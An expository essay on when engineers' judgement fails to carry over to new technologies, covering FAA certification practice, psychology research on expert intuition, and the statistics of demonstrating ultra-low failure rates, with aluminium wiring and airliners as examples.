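# When engineering judgement fails to transfer to new technologies

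## What engineering judgement is and what makes a technology new

Engineers assess a new design partly by calculation and testing and partly by engineering judgement, an expert's informal inference from mixed evidence and past experience. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a survey of what psychology can teach safety assessors, calls it "informal inference from complex evidence". In a typical case, an assessor must decide whether safety-critical software is good enough to use. The evidence covers the design, the methods behind it, the developer's quality control and the test results, but no single item comes close to proving that the software will fail as rarely as it must. The assessor weighs the items together, often without being able to say exactly how, and gives a verdict.

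Such verdicts are usually right, because most new products differ only a little from old ones. The difficulty is with transfer, which means using knowledge gained on one class of system to judge another. An engineer who judges the old class very well may judge the new one poorly and feel equally sure about both.

### What engineers use judgement for

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on showing that the systems of large airliners are safe, calls engineering and operational judgement "the basis of any showing of compliance". Formal analysis and numerical targets supplement this judgement. They were introduced because experience was becoming insufficient. In the first edition of the guidance, the FAA (1982) observed that aircraft systems had grown so complex that it was sometimes difficult to make a "responsible engineering judgment"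 from conventional analysis, tests and historical data.

Engineers use judgement to decide, among other things, how large safety margins should be. A designer adds a margin by making a part stronger than the calculated load requires, and the FAA says margins are meant to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Nobody can calculate the right allowance for undefined conditions, so designers base it on how well earlier designs with similar margins have fared.

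Engineers also use judgement to decide which failures they may leave out of an analysis. The FAA normally requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is. It makes an exception where "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that the failure would not occur, and it forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion.

Deciding that a list of hazards is complete is even harder. Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A missing branch can make the whole analysis worthless, and the diagram doesn't show that anything is missing. According to Strigini, an expert who declares a tree complete is probably comparing it with trees for similar problems and checking for the omissions found in those. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils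 of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, a retired certification specialist and four NASA researchers, explain what this means for new systems. Analysts look for hazards by asking "what if?" about each piece of a design in turn, and they cannot find an outcome this way if they are unable to conceive of it.

Finally, deciding whether to accept the design takes judgement. The FAA allows manufacturers to use a service record, which is what is known from a system's actual use, including its failures. For failures of moderate severity, a satisfactory record with similar equipment is usually enough, together with an appraisal of the design and its installation. The manufacturer has to list the differences between the old equipment and the new and explain why the old record still applies. If a failure could destroy the aircraft and the system is complex, the manufacturer must rigorously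 establish similarity "in all relevant attributes", which typically requires access to the full design data of the earlier system. Engineers still need judgement to decide which attributes are relevant.

### Where the experience is kept

Senior engineers carry only part of this experience in their heads. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues set out a well-known inventory of what engineers know, which includes customary layouts for a type of device, criteria and specifications, rules of thumb and "judgemental skills". They argue for adding methods, the explicit step-by-step procedures that one engineer can teach another. Codes, standard safety factors and test routines also record this experience, so a young engineer who follows a code benefits from lessons learned from accidents before her time. McCormick and colleagues describe aviation's established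 remedies for known hazards as sometimes "little more than cumulative scar tissue", built up in response to bad experiences.

The drawback is that people can easily apply a rule to cases unlike those that justified it. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, grew out of experience with programs that read sensors, switch modes and drive actuators and displays. McCormick and colleagues consider its value for other kinds of software unknown. Stacey and colleagues give a milder example in Six Sigma, a set of methods for reducing variation in manufacturing. Companies later applied it to product development, including things as hard to measure as communication. One of them watched a firm measure the distances between desks to learn who might be talking to whom. The firm said the exercise was useful, and it may have been, but the method's record in factories could not show whether it was.

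### Normal and radical design

The most familiar way to describe how new a design is comes from the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, who separates normal from radical design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In normal design, the engineer knows from the start how the device works, what its customary features are, and that a device built along those lines will probably do its job. Before the jet age, for example, aircraft engine designers took for granted a petrol-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine, with its cylinders in a circle if they were air-cooled and in straight banks if they were liquid-cooled. Their task was to increase the power of a known arrangement or reduce its weight or fuel consumption.

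The inventors of the turbojet had almost nothing of this kind to go on. In radical design, the designer largely doesn't know the best arrangement of the device, or even how it will work, and has "no presumption of success". The designer aims only for a machine that works well enough to justify further development. Vincenti adds that normal design makes up by far the greater part of engineering, and that the line between normal and radical design is hard to draw at middle levels of novelty.

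The middle levels matter most for transfer. People who build a radical design know that they lack experience and can test and monitor accordingly, but people who build a normal design have no such warning. Vincenti took the idea of normal design from the historian Edward Constant, who counted applying an accepted tradition under "new or more stringent conditions" as normal technology. Yet more stringent conditions can make the tradition fail. Vincenti's distinction concerns what engineers know about how a device works, and they may know this thoroughly while knowing little about how it will fail.

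### The ways a technology can be new

A finer division is therefore useful, and the FAA's definition of a "conventional" system is a starting point. A system is conventional only if its function, technological means and intended usage all match, or closely resemble, those of approved systems in common use, so a departure from precedent in any one of the three is enough to make it unconventional.

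The novelty may lie in a material, as with the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 airliner. It may lie in the operating range, the span of loads, temperatures, scales and uses over which engineers have experience. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, took a pressurised cabin higher than earlier airliners flew. Changes of scale and use also extend the operating range, but they deserve separate attention because the object itself may hardly change. McCormick and colleagues discuss plans for hundreds or even thousands of electric air taxis over a city centre at once, at least ten times today's traffic. Even if each were as reliable as a present-day helicopter, falling parts and the shortage of emergency landing sites would become larger problems than they are now. Proposals for a few people on the ground to supervise many aircraft would involve a change of use, since the safety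 of existing aircraft depends a good deal on the pilot on board.

A new failure mechanism is a different sort of novelty. A failure mechanism is the process by which a thing fails, such as fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, or thermal runaway, in which a battery's own heat drives reactions that heat it further. An engineer can see a change of material, scale or use in the specification, but not a mechanism that nobody has thought of. McCormick and colleagues give several examples from conventional aircraft. Engineers learned that engine certification had to treat ice separately from water only after an airliner lost thrust in both engines. An accident revealed a "sticky range" of temperatures in which water in the fuel causes serious trouble. Few people appreciated what volcanic ash could do until all the engines of an aircraft stopped in 1982. These mechanisms had existed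 all along, but engineers' knowledge of them was incomplete. A visible change therefore matters if it introduces a mechanism that experience has given engineers no reason to look for.

House wiring shows how little a new technology can differ visibly from the old one. In the mid-1960s a shortage of copper led American builders to use more aluminium wire. CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), a guide for householders from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports that aluminium was already used in a few high-power circuits, such as those for electric cookers and clothes dryers, and that builders extended it to the ordinary circuits that feed sockets and switches. The plastic-covered cable was hard to tell from copper cable without reading the print on its jacket, and it did the same job in the same walls. Electricians knew that aluminium conducts less well than copper, and they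 allowed for this by using wire one size thicker.

The trouble came at the connections, where several processes of deterioration raise the electrical resistance between an aluminium wire and a socket, a switch or another wire. The damage accumulates, and the connection can overheat, often without warning. A survey for the CPSC found that homes built before 1972 with aluminium wiring were 55 times more likely than copper-wired homes to have a connection at an outlet reach "Fire Hazard Conditions", which meant sparks, charring or cover-plate screws at 149°C. This ratio covers only outlets and does not give the number of fires. Reports of problems came from various parts of the country, and *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use*, by Bunten, Donaldson and McDowell, describes the serious concern and controversy they caused. The CPSC, which was by then suing 26 manufacturers,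 estimated that as many as 1.5 to 2 million homes had dangerous conditions.

Wiring ordinary household circuits with small aluminium wires was normal design by Vincenti's definition. Such a circuit differed from an ordinary copper circuit only in its material, and from an aluminium cooker circuit only in its use. Both of those older kinds of circuit had been in service for years, but that experience did not cover small aluminium wires at ordinary household connections.

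### Confidence and very small probabilities

We need a way to score judgement before we can say that it has transferred badly. One measure is calibration, the match between an expert's stated confidence and how often the expert is right. Suppose an engineer predicts whether each of 100 components will survive a test, with 90% confidence in every prediction. If about 90 predictions are correct, she is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only 70 are, she is overconfident, and a manager who planned for ten errors will face thirty. An expert can be well calibrated without insight into individual components. If 90% of all such components survive, a colleague who knows only this and predicts survival every time with 90% confidence will be perfectly calibrated, but these predictions will not help find the ten that will break.

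Scoring an engineer's judgement takes a fair number of predictions, because even a perfectly calibrated engineer who makes 20 independent predictions at 90% confidence will get five or more wrong about 4% of the time. A good score also applies only to the kind of question that produced it. Strigini asks whether an expert on the safety of electro-mechanical equipment is still trustworthy when judging equipment that runs on software, and a long run of correct verdicts on relays and motors does not answer that question.

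The difficulty is greater for the most serious failures because the rates, which engineers state per hour of operation, are so low. The FAA's figure for an aircraft is the number of times a failure is expected to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. The table applies the agency's three strictest limits to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours.

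| Failure rate per hour | One machine running without a break would fail about once in | Expected failures in the fleet's whole life | FAA term for this upper limit | Worst effect the FAA allows at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 11 years | 900 | Remote | Major |
| 1 in ten million (10⁻⁷) | 1,100 years | 9 | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 114,000 years | 0.09 | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |

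At a rate of one in ten million, the fleet's operators should expect several failures. At one in a billion, the chance of even one failure before the last aircraft retires is roughly 9%. To claim from experience that a product meets the billion-hour standard, an expert would need, as Strigini points out, to have observed a number of similar products that convincingly showed such a rate, which hardly anyone can have done.

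The billion-hour figure began as a judgement. According to the FAA, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flying hours. They guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a combined limit of one per ten million hours for such accidents. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept these numbers because aircraft certified with them, alongside fail-safe design and qualitative judgement, have had an acceptable record. It also warns that a calculated rate of one per billion hours is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

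The lower the failure rate a technology must achieve, the harder it is to transfer engineering judgement to it, and the harder it is to check the transfer. Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, explains the first difficulty in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand the events that occur about that often. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also understand events ten times rarer, and lower rates involve still more obscure causes. A difference between two designs that is harmless at one failure rate may therefore be decisive at a much lower one. Downer credits the safety of airliners largely to decades of learning from failures while keeping the basic design stable. That strategy depends on distinguishing a light modification from a new design, and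 he writes that regulators could never perfectly define a light modification. Aluminium cable must have looked like one to a builder in 1965. What signs could show engineers beforehand whether their judgement will transfer well?

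## What psychology says about when expert intuition is reliable

Psychologists have found that in many professions an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. They have had more success by asking how the expert learned to make such judgements. Daniel Kahneman and his followers ran experiments in which intuitive judgements, including those of professionals, were often wrong, while Gary Klein and his colleagues studied experienced people at work and were often impressed. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they mostly agreed. They advise anyone evaluating a judgement to ask whether the situation has regularities that can be learned, and whether this particular expert has had the chance to learn those regularities.

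### Intuition as recognition

Klein's view came from studying firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. They reconstructed each incident step by step and identified 156 points at which the officer in command could have acted differently. They found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as typical and known at once the usual response. The commanders did not feel that they were making decisions, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives a novice might have considered.

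Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has stored in memory, even if the expert cannot name the cue. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and extracted a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Years of caring for adults might therefore have made a nurse who moved to this unit more likely to misread those signs.

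### The two conditions for skilled intuition

If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The first is that the environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and a commander can learn them. Share prices offer no similar public sign of where they will go next, because traders would already have acted on it. Skill is still possible when chance plays a part, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but their better bets make money over time.

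The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. People need prolonged practice, and they need to find out quickly and unambiguously how their own judgements turned out. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if this feedback is clear and immediate, and "wicked" if it is distorted, ambiguous or late. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give weather forecasting as an example of a kind environment. A forecaster predicts rain, learns within a day whether it rained, and repeats this for years. When forecasters in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In experiments on other kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time.

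In a wicked environment, people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. If some stock is left over, a manager knows exactly what demand was, but if everything sells, she knows only that demand was at least as large as the stock. In experiments, people in this position came to underestimate demand, even after training and with a financial incentive to be accurate. An engineer learns about safety margins in much the same way. While a structure stands, she knows that its strength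 has exceeded the load, but not by how much.

### Which professions, and which tasks within them

In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) compared professions to see where expertise develops. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group mostly had predictable outcomes, good feedback and subject matter that didn't change while they were judging it. Shanteau thought researchers had disagreed about experts because those who studied decisions had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, while those who studied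 thinking had looked at fields such as physics.

Neither list includes engineers, who have something in common with both groups. They judge physical objects that obey stable laws, and they can often test a design soon after judging it. But when they judge the risk of rare failures over a thirty-year service life, they get late and sparse feedback, as people do when they forecast distant political events.

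Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Expertise can also vary within a single judgement. Bonner (1990) argued in *Experience Effects in Auditing* that an auditor's experience may help more with one component, such as choosing which cues to look at, than with another.

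Strigini finds a similar division in the work of safety assessors. He expects experienced engineers to be fairly reliable at finding design errors, because this involves looking for cues that point to a flaw, which people do well. He doesn't expect the same reliability when they estimate the probability of rare events or how strongly two factors are correlated. To do that, an expert would have to count and classify past events accurately without trying to, then combine them by something close to the rules of probability. Colleagues may still trust an assessor's estimates because she has a reputation for finding subtle faults in dozens of designs.

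Experts may feel confident in their own judgement even when it is unreliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality, so people become too sure when the evidence is both flimsy and repetitive. A safety assessor could easily encounter such evidence in a set of consistent reports that all rest on the same assumption.

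Engineers also learn from other people's experience, through codes and accident reports. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, and that nobody has to discover personally which mushrooms are poisonous. This meets part of the second condition, because a profession can gather far more experience than any one member. But students still need to practise applying what they have read, with someone to correct them. Shared knowledge can also be wrong for centuries, as it was when doctors relied on bloodletting, and a profession's records cover only the technologies it has already used.

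### What an expert on reliability must have seen

Strigini applies similar reasoning to the engineer who predicts how often a product will fail. He sets three requirements for learning to do this by intuition:

- The engineer must have met a large enough sample of similar problems, and the sample must fairly represent the whole class.
- She must have found out the correct answers, or at least where she went wrong.
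- The information available to her must have been relevant enough to predict the answer. If the evidence is always weak, even a good apprentice will learn to make only weak predictions.

The first two requirements explain why hardly anyone can have learned to recognise a rate of one failure in a billion hours. At this rate, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners introduced earlier would probably never experience a failure. If its flight-control program failed ten times as often, the fleet would still have about a 41% chance of a clean record, so an engineer could infer little from a clean record about which program the fleet had. To expect ten failures at the billion-hour rate, she would have to follow more than a hundred such fleets, which would take longer than any career.

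The third requirement is no easier to meet. An assessor of safety-critical software might base her confidence on "the observed excellence of its development process", one of Strigini's examples. That would be good evidence if she knew how often software from excellent processes fails, but for the most reliable software she has no failure rates to compare. Developers also tend to overrate their control over their own work. Strigini observes that programmers who have just fixed a fault are often wrongly convinced that the program is now correct.

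Engineers can more easily learn to judge a more modest claim. An engineer may well have known many systems that ran for about a year between failures, and she may recognise another, though someone still has to ask whether the features that remind her of the old systems are the ones that determine reliability. But a company can also demonstrate a year between failures by testing, so it has less need of her intuition. Companies rely on intuition most heavily for claims that nobody can test, which engineers have had the least opportunity to learn to judge.

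Strigini concludes that when a product must be extremely reliable, it is more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that it will fall short than one who predicts that it will succeed. Hardly any expert has the experience that would justify optimism, but plenty of engineers have seen projects miss their targets, which is enough to justify pessimism. An expert may recognise a hurried redesign or an unstable specification as something that preceded trouble on several earlier projects.

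This argument favours pessimism only as a matter of degree. A pessimist, like an optimist, has to transfer the warning signs she learned on one technology to another. Her feedback can also be one-sided. Suppose a company drops a design method because an engineer believes it causes a certain defect. If the defect then becomes no more common, the company has learned nothing about whether she was right, although Strigini suspects people will feel surer of her theory. A company that always heeds its pessimists will never find out how many good designs it has rejected.

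### How familiar solutions hide better ones

Drawing on the psychologist James Reason, Strigini explains that even in an unfamiliar case, experts know many problem-solving rules and can see the problem in abstract terms that help them find the right one. They therefore need to reason from first principles less often than other people, but when they do, they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as anyone else. Because experts rely on learned rules, Strigini expects their typical error to be applying a well-learned rule to the wrong situation.

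Psychologists call one form of this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea comes to mind and prevents people from considering others. Abraham Luchins first demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water using jugs. Participants solved five problems by the same method, then received another that could not be solved that way but could be solved by a simpler method. About 64% failed to solve it. In a later experiment, only 5% of people who had not practised the first method failed.

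Practice on five puzzles does not make anyone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, studied chess players, whose ratings measure skill precisely. They asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position that could be won in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence, and the other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives the percentage of each group who found the three-move win.

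| Players, with their skill in standard deviations above the average player | Familiar solution available | Familiar solution removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2) | – | 63% |
| Class B (1) | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | – | 0% |

All the strong players could find the shorter win, but most missed it while the familiar one was also on the board. The distraction reduced their performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, whom they would almost never lose to in a game. Bilalić and colleagues found similar differences with other positions, and when they asked for the best solution instead of the shortest.

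They then recorded the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said they had found the smothered mate and were looking for something quicker, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. The players sincerely believed they were searching with an open mind. An engineer who says she has considered the alternatives to a familiar design may be equally sincere, so her report is weak evidence that she has.

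The same experiments also give some support to experts, since half the International Masters escaped the effect and no Candidate Masters did. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) concluded in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* that more expert players were less prone to it. The effect also depends on whether the familiar solution still works. For *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. In some positions the familiar move was a blunder, and there every expert and most of the novices avoided it.

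A chess player can see within a minute or two that a move loses. But a familiar engineering solution that is wrong for a new technology may still work well on the day of the test and for years afterwards. Like the players whose smothered mate worked, the engineer then has no reason to keep looking.

### Omissions that nobody notices

Unlike a chess player, who can see every piece, a safety engineer must also think of causes that nobody has written down. In experiments published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a fault tree for a car that will not start. Some participants saw a full tree, with branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on. Others saw a tree with several main branches removed. Everyone estimated how often each branch would be the cause, including a final branch for "all other problems".

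People with the shortened tree should have assigned the missing causes to that final branch, but they increased its share far too little. Professional car mechanics made the same mistake even though they worked with such causes every day, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain it. An engineer reviewing a fault tree for a new technology has the same weakness and may not know the missing causes at all.

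Klein's "premortem" is one attempt at a remedy. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down the reasons. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein both favour the method because people produce more criticisms when told that failure is certain, and because doubters tend to fall silent once an organisation has committed to a plan. It should help reveal causes that someone in the room knows about but has not mentioned, though it can do little about a failure mechanism that nobody there can imagine.

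### Whether experts notice that a case is unfamiliar

These errors would matter less if experts could tell when a situation was unfamiliar. Klein thinks good experts often can, and he regards recognising anomalies as a mark of real expertise. One officer in his fireground study led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed that the fire did not fit the pattern he expected.

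This is good evidence that experts can notice a mismatch, but poor evidence of how often they do. The researchers found only three such cases among the 156 decision points. They relied on what commanders remembered, and a commander cannot report a mismatch that he missed. They also set out to study how commanders made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. The officer in the house also had the advantage of seeing his expectations fail within minutes. With aluminium wiring, the lights came on as usual while the connections deteriorated out of sight.

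Klein also argues that some professions know their own limits. He finds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. For instance, a structural engineer knows to consult a colleague who works with a different material on questions about that material. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, but they offer the observation as an impression from Klein's work and give no measurements. It also applies best where the boundary between specialisms is already well known. In 1965, for example, an electrician had no colleague who specialised in small aluminium wires at household sockets.

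Deeper causal knowledge could help experts adapt even when a problem does not fit the patterns they have learned. Larrick and Feiler report that kidney specialists draw on basic science more than medical students do when a patient has complicated symptoms. Expert physicists sort problems by the underlying principle, such as conservation of momentum, while novices notice features such as a slope. An engineer who understands why an old design worked should be better able to tell which changes matter.

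An experiment with the card game bridge suggests that such adaptation has limits. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules and had experts and novices play against a computer. The experts still played better overall, but changes to the game's deep structure gave them more trouble than they gave the novices, who suffered more from changes to its appearance. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a different game, in which bridge players are not experts. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of experts within their own field. But an engineer who moves to a new technology also leaves her field, so the result bears directly on transfer. It suggests that she will probably do better than a beginner but find some changes harder than a beginner would, so it is risky to trust her judgement as much as before.

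Experts who realise that they are out of their depth still have to find an answer. In one case in Klein's study, several huge tanks of crude oil at a pumping station burned for almost a week in 1983. Nobody there had seen anything like it, and one captain noticed "blank stares" on the faces of even his most able colleagues. The officers deliberated at length, as people must when they recognise no familiar pattern. They sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the road, but the wind broke it up. They had steel pipes specially made to carry foam over the rim of a tank, but the heat burned the foam off. Specialists from an oil company, who by the fire officers' account arrived full of confidence, also failed. The crews succeeded only after two men from another company joined them. In the chiefs' view, these men knew exactly what to do. Engineers working with a new technology may have no such experts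 to call, and then they have to rely on the records of older systems.

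## What a safe record with old systems proves about a new one

A service record is primarily evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose a machine has a constant failure rate of λ per hour and has run for T hours without failing. The chance of such a run is e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, that chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. An engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. For a thousand failure-free hours, that limit is about one failure per 333 hours.

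If engineers applied this rule to many machines, they would wrongly pass no more than 5% of them. The share of passed machines that meet the limit could still be below 95%, because it also depends on how many machines were good to begin with. The rule also assumes that future hours will resemble the recorded ones and that someone would notice a failure. The assumption of a constant failure rate was wrong for aluminium wiring, whose connections deteriorated over the years, so a first year without failures showed little about the tenth.

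### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

By the same rule, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to show a rate of fewer than one failure per billion hours. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

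Even if a manufacturer corrects faults as they appear and extrapolates the improvement, reaching the target can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

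Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test, because testers can simulate years of use quickly. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target would take about 16 months. They warn that slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second for each input. Testers can't compress time this way for a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

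Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and then sees T hours without failure should give even odds that the system will last another T hours. A short test can support a strong claim only if the observer already had good reason to believe it. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test essentially has to hold that belief before the test begins.

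The obvious evidence that a new product will meet its required failure rate is the record of earlier products. Suppose a company's design method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and every project, including the next, has the same unknown chance of success. If all values of that chance were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, leaving a one in ten chance that the new product will miss its target. Even this estimate is generous, because a project counts as a success only if its product achieved the required failure rate, and few companies have measured that.

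The calculation also depends on the new product being similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

Littlewood and Strigini report that the 1985 aviation software guidelines set no numerical limit for software errors because the drafters had found no way of estimating the probability of such errors that they trusted enough to set one. The guidelines described good practice instead. Strigini writes that in such cases assessors tend to treat engineering judgement as "either the ultimate or the sole basis for evaluation".

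### When the old record may not apply

Much of what assessors then have to judge is the problem of relevance, the difficulty of knowing whether a test or past record resembles real use in the respects that matter. A small model shows how much depends on it. Let q be the probability that the old record applies to the new system. If it applies, the new system fails at the old rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it doesn't, a new failure mechanism causes failures at 10⁻⁴ per hour. An engineer who is 99% sure that the record applies should expect a rate of:

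0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is eleven times the old rate, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that the record is irrelevant. The table shows how much a longer record, or less doubt about its relevance, would help the engineer.

| Old failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Probability that the record applies (q) | Expected rate for the new system |
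|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 99.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 99.99% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Making the old record a hundred times as long lowers the new system's expected failure rate by only about 9%, while a tenfold reduction in doubt about the record's relevance lowers it by more than 80%. Once the old record is reasonably long, the expected rate can depend mostly on that doubt.

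Experience with the new system changes q, the probability that it has the new mechanism. If 10,000 of a million such systems have the mechanism, about 950 of those will fail in the first 1,000 hours, along with about 99 of the 990,000 that lack it. A failure in that time therefore raises q from 1% to about 90%. Battery failures soon after the Boeing 787 entered service discredited Boeing's estimate in much the same way.

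Operation without failure changes the estimate far more slowly than a failure does. If the system runs for 10,000 hours without failing, the probability of the new mechanism falls only to about 0.4%, because more than a third of the systems that have it would also survive that long. The expected failure rate is then 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, still nearly five times the old rate.

These figures depend on the failure rate assumed for the new mechanism, which nobody knows in advance. A mechanism that caused failures much more often than once in T hours would probably have caused one by then, and one that caused them much less often would add little to the risk. After T failure-free hours, the rate that adds most to the risk is therefore about 1/T, and the doubt then adds roughly 0.37 × (1 − q)/T to the expected failure rate. With 1% doubt, this addition falls below one in a billion per hour after 3.7 million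 hours, which the imaginary fleet would fly in about 15 months. A relevant record is therefore very valuable even when some doubt remains, provided that the old rate was low enough and the operators can tolerate the risk in the meantime.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claim that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically each time it is used. If the assessors are 99% sure of the claim, and the chance would be no worse than one in 1,000 if they were wrong, the lowest chance of failure they can promise at first is about one in 100,000 per use. Claiming an even lower chance with the same confidence would still leave that figure at about one in 100,000. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful assessments proved badly wrong.

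The risk depends on how dangerous the new system would be if the main safety claim were false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a chance of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. Strigini recommends "backup claims", which rest on separate evidence and should still hold if the main claim is false. If the manufacturer could show that even a bad model would have no more than a 10⁻⁴ chance of an accident, the passenger's risk would fall a hundredfold.

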